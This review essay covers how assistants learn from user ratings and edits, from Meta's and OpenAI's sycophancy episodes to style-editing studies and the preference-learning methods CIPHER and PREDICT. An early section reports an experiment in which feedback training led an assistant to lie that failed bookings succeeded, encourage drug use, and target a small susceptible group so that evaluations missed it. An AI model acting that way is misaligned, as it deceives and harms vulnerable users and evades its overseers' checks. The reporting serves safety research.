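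Meta's experience shows the value of a measure that the training doesn't directly target. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive models for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's main reward came from a model that predicts which of two replies trained annotators would prefer. On conversations with real users, this reward model favoured version 12's replies over its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% in an A/B test, and version 12 used far too many emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimized too hard for an unreliable reward, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

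Meta was more cautious with users' own signals, which it found noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end it used only two, whether a person gave a thumbs-up and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used those to select training examples.

Engagement isn't the same as benefit either, and it is a poor measure of skills that rarely come up in social chat. Version 7 of Meta's model scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from, but few people chatting with a character on Instagram would have noticed the difference.

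OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would revise how it collects feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. This addresses the right problem but is hard to do, because users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds, while someone who takes bad advice may not regret it for months and may never connect the regret with the conversation.

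### A warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues published experiments on this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the assistant on the responses that got especially good or bad ratings.

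In one scenario, users asked the assistant to book something, and the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use and gave good ratings when they got it, and the assistant learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

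More worryingly, in an experiment where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to give it to those users and behave properly with everyone else. Each conversation included background on the user, so the assistant could encourage drug use among the 2% without losing good ratings from the other 98%. This also happened when the background didn't say outright that the susceptible users were gullible.

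Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity average over ordinary users, so they are poor at finding behaviour that the model shows to only a few. They often showed no change from the original model, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

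These experiments show what training does when users give such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, and they call one of their four scenarios unrealistic. The GPT-4o episode confirmed that rewarding approval can make a model more sycophantic without standard evaluations detecting it, which is the milder part of the warning. OpenAI's post-mortems don't describe a model that singles out vulnerable users.

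### Why approval favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward will make a model more sycophantic. If training maximises the reward *r* with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives response *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

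where *π*<sub>base</sub> is the model before this training and *β* is the strength of the training. Every response gets multiplied by a weight that grows with its reward. Agreement with a user's mistake therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

Suppose the original model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing responses have, on average, twice the weight of other responses. Retraining raises the rate of agreement to (0.2 × 2)/(0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or 33%. With four times the weight, the rate rises to 50%. If the original model agreed only 0.1% of the time, four times the weight would raise the rate to 0.4%. Retraining is therefore fairly safe for a model that rarely agrees with mistakes, but it can make a moderately agreeable model much worse.

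Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards learned from human preferences favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

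Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the user who wrote the prompt, who is poorly placed to catch their own mistakes.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give reasons not to blame human feedback in general. They used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users in three collections of human preferences. For each collection they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

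| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was harmless, since a response should agree with a user who is right. The exception is the 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, where real users clearly favoured responses that endorsed invalid claims about morality or relationships. That fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the responses. The paid workers also preferred agreement more overall.

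### A crowd's approval and one person's style

Even if every click matched the user's considered judgement, pooling the clicks wouldn't teach a model any one person's style. Suppose 70% of users like emails that open with a pleasantry and 30% prefer emails without one, and each gives a thumbs-up (worth 1) or a thumbs-down (worth −1) accordingly. A model that always writes the pleasantry averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, one that writes it 70% of the time averages 0.16, and one that never writes it averages −0.4. Training for the highest average therefore pushes the model to write it every time, even for the 30% who don't want it. A penalty for moving away from the original model would make this result less extreme, but it wouldn't help the model tell the two groups apart.

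The model can serve both groups only if the prompt contains some clue about which group the user is in. It can then learn to leave out the pleasantry for people who seem brisk. The assistant in the simulated experiments used the same ability to pick out the 2% of users who were susceptible. Williams and colleagues also make this comparison, and they expect the harm to get worse if each user has a separately trained adapter, though they didn't test this.

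A user profile added to the prompt to help a model match someone's tone can also make the model less likely to tell them they're wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that adding a profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, with no change to the weights. A previous conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different user. A long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the length of the prompt can't explain the effect.

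Both companies want to move away from one model for everybody. OpenAI conceded that a single default personality can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and planned to offer a choice of personalities and let users give feedback that directly affects their own conversations. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programmers probably agree more about style than Cursor's users as a whole. These plans would reduce the conflict between users with different tastes, but a model trained on one person's ratings would still learn what pleases that person in the moment. It would also learn slowly, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the person liked the tone, the facts or the flattery.

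## Editing a draft by hand to recover one's own style

A rewrite is more informative than a thumbs-down because it shows which words the person objected to and what they wanted instead. People who edit a draft can replace every word, but few do, so some of the model's style usually remains.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can make a model's draft sound like them. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

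### Vows, apologies and eulogies

The study used eight kinds of writing in which people in an earlier survey had said their own style matters. These included wedding vows, apologies, letters of condolence and eulogies. Each participant chose six, and the researchers randomly assigned four of those for editing and two for writing without help.

For every task, participants first listed invented details, such as where the couple met. In the four editing tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these details into a draft of about 150 words. Participants then spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like them. The two texts they wrote alone, called control texts, served as samples of their natural style.

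Baumler and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 81. They left out anyone who didn't finish or never edited a draft, so the results describe people who make at least some effort.

### How to measure style

The main measure, LUAR, is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The version in this study was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). Training moved the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart, so an embedding can reflect writing habits that nobody has named.

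The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (1, 2) and (2, 1), which have far fewer numbers than real embeddings, it is 4/5 = 0.8.

Baumler and colleagues chose LUAR after testing six models on the control texts. Given one text, each model had to find the same person's other text among 81 candidates. LUAR ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. That is impressive for such short texts, but far from reliable identification. LUAR is much more accurate with more text. On blog posts, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that LUAR rated a same-author pair as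 more similar than a different-author pair 76% of the time with single posts and 96% with five posts combined.

### Closer to the writer, closer still to the model

The table gives each difference as Hedges' *g*, the number of standard deviations between two averages. All these differences were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Result | Size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and edited text, similarity to the person's control texts | Edited text more similar | 0.55 |
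| Draft and edited text, similarity to model text | Edited text less similar | 0.41 |
| Edited text, similarity to own and other people's control texts | Closer to own | 0.56 |
| Edited text, similarity to model text and own control texts | Closer to model text | 1.43 |
| Edited and control texts, similarity between different people | Edited texts more alike | 1.42 |
| Edited texts and drafts, similarity between different people | Edited texts less alike | 0.69 |

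Editing clearly worked to some extent, and it moved the drafts towards each person's own style, not just towards human writing in general. But the edited texts stayed much closer to model text than to the person's own writing. They were also closer to other people's edited texts than to the same person's control texts (*g* = 1.14). People made individual changes but left in much the same parts of the model's style.

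The changes in similarity were small. On tasks where participants gave style the highest importance, estimated similarity to their own writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, and similarity to model text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The 0.56 is hard to judge without knowing how similar two unassisted texts by the same person usually are. If a person's apology and wedding speech have a similarity of only 0.6, then 0.56 is nearly as close as an edited text could get. The control texts were also written for different tasks from the edited ones, and Baumler and colleagues accept that this may have made the edited texts seem less like their writers' own work than they were.

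Participants varied in how much they edited. In an apology, one participant switched to British spelling and replaced "I regret causing you pain" with an admission of "causing a bit of a scene". The word-level edit distance was 32% of the text's length, and similarity to the person's own writing rose by 0.20. In wedding vows, another participant changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and made a few other small changes. The edit distance was 9%, and similarity fell by 0.03. Across the study, people who changed more characters tended to gain more similarity, but the correlation was modest (0.32).

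### Writers thought the edited texts sounded like them

Participants rated their edited texts as more like them than the original drafts (*g* = 0.56), and no less like them than the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR (0.24). For future writing of this kind, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft unedited.

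The ratings may be a little generous. People gave them right after doing the work, and the researchers had told them that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, though everyone received it. The participants also weren't going to send these letters, and someone apologising to a real friend might be harder to satisfy.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the ratings and the measurements. People may overlook traces of the model's style, or LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their style.

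Some evidence suggests that participants overlooked signs of model writing. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts that people edited, but at most once in all the control texts. Participants removed each word only twice. They did better with the em dash, a well-known sign of model writing, but removed only 23% of the 254 in the drafts. LUAR probably detects real traces of model style, since *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors also help to identify machine-generated text.

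LUAR's similarity score also appears to reflect things most people wouldn't call style. One participant added two lines with a typo and no space after two commas, which raised similarity to their own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. With those slips corrected, similarity was only 0.70, so more than 40% of the gain came from the slips. That participant had left out the space after every comma in their control text, so LUAR had detected a real habit, but they may not have wanted to keep it.

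LUAR may also confuse style with subject matter. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that separating the two completely may be impossible. But subject matter probably doesn't explain the main result. Baumler and colleagues compared each edited text with model texts and with the person's control texts, and both sets covered the same kinds of task, so neither had an advantage in topic. They also repeated the analysis with CISR, which *STEB* (2026) describes as a model that learns from pairs of texts by one author on different topics. The edited texts were again closer to model text, by an even larger margin (*g* = 2.30).

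CISR and LUAR gave opposite results for two small groups. CISR measured the unedited drafts as closer to the writing of white participants than to that of participants from other ethnic groups who wanted their ethnicity to come across, while LUAR measured the reverse. The groups had only 10 and 23 people, so neither result is reliable.

### What would settle it

A useful experiment would be to highlight the model-like features that remain in people's edited text and let them edit again. People who changed those features and preferred the new version in a blind comparison weeks later had probably overlooked them the first time, while people who left them alone probably didn't mind them. Some participants should see random phrases highlighted instead, because people may start to dislike any phrase that software has flagged.

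In another experiment, friends or relatives would try to tell a person's edited letters from their unassisted ones. If they could do so reliably, the traces would matter to readers even if the writer didn't mind them. The study didn't include readers, and someone who receives an apology may care more than the writer does whether it sounds like the writer.

The existing data suggest that indifference is partly why edited drafts keep some of the model's style. Participants' edits reduced similarity to model text only about half as much when they thought style was less important to the task. But indifference is unlikely to explain everything, because people left most of the model's characteristic words in place even though nearly all of them said style was very important.

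The loss of variety is a problem under either explanation, because no writer can detect it in their own letter. A phrase can suit one person perfectly and also appear in everyone else's letters.

### What professional writers correct

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024 preprint, published at the CHI conference in 2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu paid professional writers to improve model prose, whereas participants in the previous study were trying to sound like themselves. The researchers took about 1,200 paragraphs from publications such as the New Yorker and had GPT-4o write a question that each paragraph could answer. After discarding questions that were badly formed or too specific, they had three models answer the rest with new paragraphs, prompting them to be original, avoid clichés and favour subtext.

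Eight writers edited 200 of these paragraphs and labelled each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 resulting labels into seven categories:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, which tells readers what they could infer
- purple prose, meaning needlessly ornate writing
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tense

With these categories, 18 writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs. The collection, LAMP, also includes each writer's score for a paragraph before and after editing. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The proportions were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models are old, so current ones may have different faults.

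The researchers also tested whether models could find and fix the faults themselves. A model first marked the problem phrases, using a few of the writers' edits as examples, and then rewrote each one. One draft contained this sentence:

> Janet lay in bed each night, her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts

A professional writer preferred "Each night, Janet lay prone in her bed and unable to sleep", but the model's version, "Janet lay in bed each night, unable to sleep", is arguably better. Models were worse at adding detail. Where a draft described a character's irritation turning to calm, a writer added that the noise at least meant someone else was awake, while the model added that it lulled her into a "trance-like state".

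Twelve of the writers then ranked sets of three versions of the same paragraph without knowing which was which. Three writers judged each of the 200 sets. The professionally edited version had an average rank of about 1.5, the model-edited version 2.0 and the original draft 2.5. The professionally edited version came first 65% of the time, and the original came last 60% of the time.

Models were fairly good at finding faults. On a measure of overlap between marked passages, they scored 0.46 against the writers, and the writers scored 0.57 against one another. The model's average rank didn't improve when a writer marked the faults for it, so the difficulty was in rewriting the passages.

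### Using the edits to choose among drafts

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used LAMP to train a reward model that scores writing quality. By then the collection had 1,282 paragraphs. They used 1,000 for training and made four training examples from each. In two, the reward model was given the draft and the edited version, in either order, and had to pick the edited one. In the other two, it was given one version and had to predict the editor's score.

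They tested it on five collections of paired texts. The table compares its accuracy with that of Pangram, a program trained only to detect AI-generated text. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Texts compared | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| Published authors and model imitations | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| New Yorker stories and model stories, in any pairing | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Model drafts, model-edited and writer-edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
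| Award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Pairs of model responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o averaged only 40.9% when asked to choose, largely because it nearly always preferred the model imitations to the published authors. The reward model scored 74.3%, but its results on edited drafts are better evidence that it learned something about quality. A program that only detects machine-written text can get a perfect score on the easiest collection. In the collections of imitations, the benchmark counts the published author's text as better, though nobody judged the pairs.

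The researchers also used it to choose among candidates. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit drafts the way the LAMP writers had. Then, for each of 100 drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and picked the highest-scoring one. By the best-of-*n* formula, this selection shifts the distribution of edited versions by a KL divergence of at most 2.05 nats.

Nine professional writers ranked the chosen version, the original draft and a random edited version that had scored at least as well as the draft. The chosen version had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the original 2.26. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons overall, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, so small differences in score are a poor guide to which version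 a writer will prefer.

In a later version, the researchers added paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data and scored each one 10. They gave every published paragraph by creative-writing students 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and various language models between 4.8 and 6.6. That ranking is plausible, but it partly reflects the scores the researchers chose for the training data.

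### What one standard leaves out

The LAMP writers often agreed that a phrase was bad but not on what should replace it. Three of them edited a paragraph in which numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One wrote "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height", and the third deleted the phrase. A reward model trained on all three edits can learn that the original phrase should be changed, but not which edit a particular writer would prefer.

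Pooling editors' preferences can even favour a version that none of them would have chosen. Suppose three editors each give their own version 9 out of 10 and the other two versions 5. Each version then averages 6.3. A fourth version that all three editors rate 7 has the highest average, so a reward model that predicts average scores would rank it first. If thousands of people used that reward model, their writing would become more alike, even if each text got better.

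Pooling also hides how strict each editor is. One LAMP writer gave the drafts a median score of 7, and another gave them a median of 2. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every writer had the same average and spread. Rescaling is sensible if the second writer is just a harsh marker, but it discards useful information if that writer strongly dislikes this kind of prose.

The standard also depends on who the editors are. Most of the LAMP writers had studied creative writing at graduate level in the United States, and about three-quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction. The reward model predicted the public's choices only slightly better than chance, which suggests that many readers want something else, although those judgements may also be noisy. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly found that ordinary readers preferred AI writing to human writing, while experts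 strongly preferred human writing when the models had only been prompted. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled individual readers' preferences and found two clusters, with most general readers in one of them.

A standard of good prose can conflict with a person's own style. In Baumler and colleagues' study, one participant added the line "She will forever be a part of our lives" to a draft letter. A LAMP editor would probably have cut it as a cliché. Edits that made a text less grammatically conventional also tended to make it more like the person's other writing. A reward model trained on professional edits would probably give lower scores to both kinds of change, although nobody has tested one on such letters.

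A shared standard can still be useful. The professional writers agreed moderately well on which versions they preferred, and few people would object to cutting a phrase like "whirlpool of restless thoughts". A better first draft might also help people who want to restyle it themselves. Participants who preferred to write alone were more likely than the others to cite the drafts' lack of originality. The effort of fixing the style mattered about equally to both groups.

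Training a separate reward model for each editor would preserve their differences, and the LAMP records show who edited what. But ten of the 18 writers edited 25 paragraphs or fewer, which is very little to train on. A system that learns one person's preferences has to learn much more from each edit, for instance by inferring the reason for it.

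## PRELUDE and CIPHER: turning edits into written preferences

Gao and colleagues use a language model to describe the preference behind each edit in a short phrase, and add that phrase to later prompts. They call the general setting PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the costs and risks of fine-tuning a model for each user.

The aim in PRELUDE is to minimise the total amount of editing over *T* requests:

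$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the draft for request *t*, *y′*<sub>t</sub> is the edited version, and Δ is the edit distance in tokens. The system has no separate training period, so it has to learn while the person is using it.

### How CIPHER handles a request

CIPHER keeps a history of past requests. For each one, it stores a preference and an embedding of the source material, such as the notes for an email. A new request goes through six steps:

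1. The software computes an embedding of the new notes and retrieves the *k* past requests with the most similar embeddings.
2. If *k* is more than 1, the model merges the retrieved preferences into one short phrase.
3. The model writes a draft from the notes and that phrase.
4. The person edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance is above a threshold, the model compares the two versions and infers a new preference. Otherwise, the software keeps the phrase it used for the draft.
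6. The software stores the resulting preference with the embedding of the notes.

Suppose the history is empty when a user asks for the budget email described earlier. The model has no preference to follow, so it opens with its usual pleasantry. The user deletes that and changes two words, an edit distance of about 8. If the threshold is 5, the software shows the model both versions and asks what they reveal about the user. The model might answer "direct, no opening pleasantries", and the software stores that phrase with the budget notes.

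A week later, the person needs an email about an unpaid invoice. The software retrieves the phrase, the draft gets straight to the point, and the person changes only one word. Because that edit is below the threshold, the software stores the same phrase again, this time with the invoice notes. Gao and colleagues skip the inference step because a model prompted to explain a tiny edit would output that the user has no preference.

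Then the person writes to a friend whose father has died. The history contains only work emails, and CIPHER retrieves the most similar ones, however dissimilar they are, so the draft is probably too blunt. The person adds warmth, and the software stores "warm, personal" with these notes, which should help with the next letter of this kind.

### Two hundred texts for a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. Each run had 200 requests, and GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user first decided whether a draft suited its preference and rewrote the draft only if it didn't. Without that first step, GPT-4 edited every draft.

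The user's preference depended on the document's source, which the assistant wasn't told. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief, with bullet points, while summaries of news articles had to be playful stories for young children. There were five sources for summaries and four for emails.

The table gives the total edit distance over 200 requests, averaged over three runs:

| What the assistant knew about the user | Summaries | Emails |
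|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits from similar requests, as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER, with preferences from five similar requests | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

(The experiment used two embedding models, and the rows for examples and CIPHER show the better result for each task. With the other embedding model, CIPHER scored 35,811 and 10,058.)

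CIPHER reduced editing by 32% on summaries and 73% on emails. This closed 37% of the gap between no learning and knowing the true preference for summaries, and 78% for emails. An average summary needed 165 tokens of editing with CIPHER, 241 without learning and 33 with the true preference.

The email result looks better but is hard to interpret. With four sources, random retrieval would find a past email from the right source about 25% of the time, and CIPHER did so only 25–27% of the time. Yet the preference it used for the draft was closest to the right source's preference in 36–49% of cases, even though that preference depends on the new notes only through retrieval. Either one of these figures is wrong, or retrieval consistently picked the same wrong sources. On summaries, the versions of CIPHER in the table found the right source 66–76% of the time, so the summaries are much better evidence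 that matching contexts helps.

### Why one preference for everything made summaries worse

Two of the methods in the table inferred a single preference and applied it to every document. On summaries, both did worse than learning nothing. The 65,218 figure varied much more between runs (standard deviation 17,466) than the 57,915 figure (standard deviation 2,210).

Gao and colleagues suggest that a general preference pushes the model towards one style, which the user has to undo whenever it is wrong. Turning a plain summary of a Wikipedia page into bullet points takes some editing, but a summary written as a bedtime story takes more because the user also has to remove the story.

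Suppose a plain draft needs 240 tokens of editing for each of the five sources. Applying a preference that suits one source to all five might reduce the editing to 40 tokens for that source and increase it to 340 for each of the other four. The average would rise to (40 + 4 × 340)/5 = 280 tokens, even though the preference was exactly right for one source. The prompt causes this drift without any change to the model's weights.

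On emails, the single preference did better than using no preference. A wrong guess probably did less damage there because the email preferences had more in common, with two asking for informal or casual writing and two for a professional tone.

CIPHER also inferred preferences that were too general. The most common failure was an incomplete description of an edit, which often left out "brief" or the user's preference for the second person. Merging retrieved preferences made this worse. If some were "second-person narrative" and others were "narrative", the merged phrase was often just "narrative".

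The prompts probably contributed to this. Their instructions were to give the user's "generic preference" in a short phrase and to include only widely used preferences. A model following them would tend to leave out whatever was unusual about the person.

### What the human evaluators saw

Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people, both on summaries. In the first, seven people they knew compared 15 pairs of summaries, judging each against a stated preference. By majority vote, CIPHER beat the method that used past edits as examples in 11 of the 15 pairs (73.3%). Against summaries written with the true preference, its reported win rate was 23.7%, which isn't possible with 15 pairs and may be a misprint for 26.7% (4 of 15).

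In the second test, three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries to fit stated preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference. Each person's edits to CIPHER's summaries totaled 211 tokens on average. If half of the 20 were CIPHER's, that is about 21 tokens per summary, far fewer than the simulated user's average of 165. The simulated average includes early requests, when CIPHER knew little, but people may also edit much less than GPT-4 does.

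Neither test shows whether CIPHER can learn a real person's preferences, because the evaluators applied preferences the researchers had written. Misra and colleagues, who reuse the same two tasks for fine-tuning, also leave a study with people to future work.

### PREDICT and PROSE: more precise descriptions

Later work suggests that both the method and the test from the original 2024 experiments could be improved. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks its own descriptions of the user's preferences. It writes a text using the current preferences, compares that with the user's version, revises the preferences and tries again, up to three times. It also splits compound preferences, such as "a tweet with emojis and alliteration", into parts that it can keep or drop separately. A language model then scores each part from −2 to 2 for how well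 it fits the user's past texts, and the software drops any part that averages below 0.25.

They also criticise PRELUDE's use of edit distance. In one example, GPT-4o wrote two haiku about hot dogs from the same prompt, then a plain sentence on the subject. The first haiku was closer in edit distance to the sentence (16 tokens) than to the other haiku (17 tokens).

A draft also influences the person who edits it. In a second example, the assistant wrongly inferred that the user liked a question-and-answer format. The simulated user only wanted the text to suit young children, so it simplified the wording and kept the questions. When the simulated user wrote the same summary from scratch, it used two ordinary paragraphs. Learning from the edited version could therefore reinforce the assistant's wrong inference.

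The PREDICT paper's own benchmark, PLUME, has the assistant and the simulated user write separately. On its scale, 0% is the score of an assistant that knows nothing about the user, and 100% is the score of one that knows the true preference. PREDICT scored 41 percentage points higher than CIPHER. But a version with PREDICT's prompts and none of its new steps came within about 9 points of the full method, so better prompts account for roughly three-quarters of the gain. PREDICT's prompt asks for precision and forbids softening existing preferences, nearly the opposite of CIPHER's request for something generic.

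In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested PROSE, a successor to CIPHER, with four models. PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, and about 21 of those points came from better prompts. Written preferences also worked better with stronger models, so current models would probably do better than the original GPT-4 results suggest.

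Sixteen people preferred texts written with PROSE's preferences plus past examples to CIPHER's texts 91.8% of the time, and to texts written with the examples alone 69.4% of the time. The texts were again written for invented preferences.

More recent systems apply the same idea to other tasks. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes PREFINE, which keeps a hypothesis about what the user wants from a software tool and revises it after each session. *TellOnce* (2026) carries a user's corrections into a coding agent's later tasks. With one model, the agent broke learned preferences 34.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the best earlier method. Its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative, which suggests that remembering preferences needn't make an agent much worse at its tasks.

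### Tests with real writing and real people

Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, used real texts instead of invented preferences, including emails by 15 Enron employees. They trained a small model to write style rules for each request, which a larger model with fixed weights then followed. Human judges compared the results with what the person had written. In 73.4% of cases, they chose this method over giving the large model a few examples.

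The judges also chose it 92.2% of the time over a small model trained directly on the person's texts. That comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because the small model had to write the text itself. In interviews, judges said the small model often invented important facts. A larger fine-tuned model might have made fewer such mistakes.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) is the closest test of PRELUDE with people, and it found little sign that inferring preferences helped. Participants revised ten summaries for an assigned audience, either young children watching television or busy managers. Some got summaries from a model that saw their previous edits as examples, some from one that kept a running list of inferred preferences, and some from one that did not learn from their edits.

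In a simulation with GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods beat the third after a single edit, then stopped improving. With human users, the examples produced no significant improvement. Summaries based on the running list needed less editing over time, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result. All eight people in this group seemed to cut sentences with little or no rewriting, and the slower software may have driven away the more careful participants. The researchers conclude that learning preferences did not benefit people.

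That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people but analysed only 30, and the largest group had 13, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also left out CIPHER's retrieval step, though this probably mattered little because each participant wrote for only one audience.

The difference between people and simulated users is more convincing. GPT-4o's revisions for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. A person who deletes two sentences because they are in a hurry gives the system much less to learn from.

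Real edits can also mislead. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical notes, warns against treating every change a clinician makes as the correct answer. CIPHER has a similar problem because it looks for a lasting preference behind any edit above its threshold, even if the person only corrected a date in several places.

### Writing Styles and Styles

Commercial assistants now have features for learning a person's style too. OpenAI announced Writing Styles for ChatGPT Work in September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT To Write Like You* (2026), users connect services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, and ChatGPT analyses the messages they have written. OpenAI says the feature picks up favourite phrases, sign-offs and unusual capitalisation. Anthropic already had Styles, which builds a custom style for Claude from writing that the user uploads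 or pastes.

OpenAI has not explained how Writing Styles works. It might store a description, add samples to the prompt or do something else. The method matters to anyone who wants to check or correct what the feature has learned. It also matters whether the feature keeps separate styles for different readers, because a single style learned from both Slack jokes and letters to clients could fail in the same way as the single preference for summaries.

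Both products start from a person's writing instead of their edits, so no draft influences what the person writes. This is less of an advantage if the writing samples began as a model's drafts. In Baumler and colleagues' study, people left much of the model's style in the letters they edited, so a system that learns from such letters could treat the model's habits as the person's own.

### What a written preference leaves out

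A written preference is easy to correct. Someone who sees "always informal" can limit it to messages to friends, and the next draft will reflect the change. But the system has to study the person's writing, which reduces their privacy, and Gao and colleagues say that users should be able to withdraw consent at any time.

A user can read a written preference and still miss a mistake in it. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose between situations in which they would want help with drafting. They said urgency mattered most, but it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. The study didn't look at writing style, but people may be just as wrong about their own.

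Removing a preference from CIPHER is also harder than deleting one line. Whenever the user barely edits a draft, the software stores another copy of the phrase used to write it. Merged phrases can contain parts of older ones too. Someone who deletes "no opening pleasantries" from the budget email's entry would still have it in the invoice email's entry. A usable product would need to track these copies or keep one list for the user to edit.

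Some preferences are hard to put into words. In Gröner and Chiou's study, the model correctly noted that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but its later summaries didn't get shorter because the note gave no length. Formats can also be hard to describe. When a simulated user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to infer a list of features such as hashtags and emojis, which aren't enough to make a summary a tweet.

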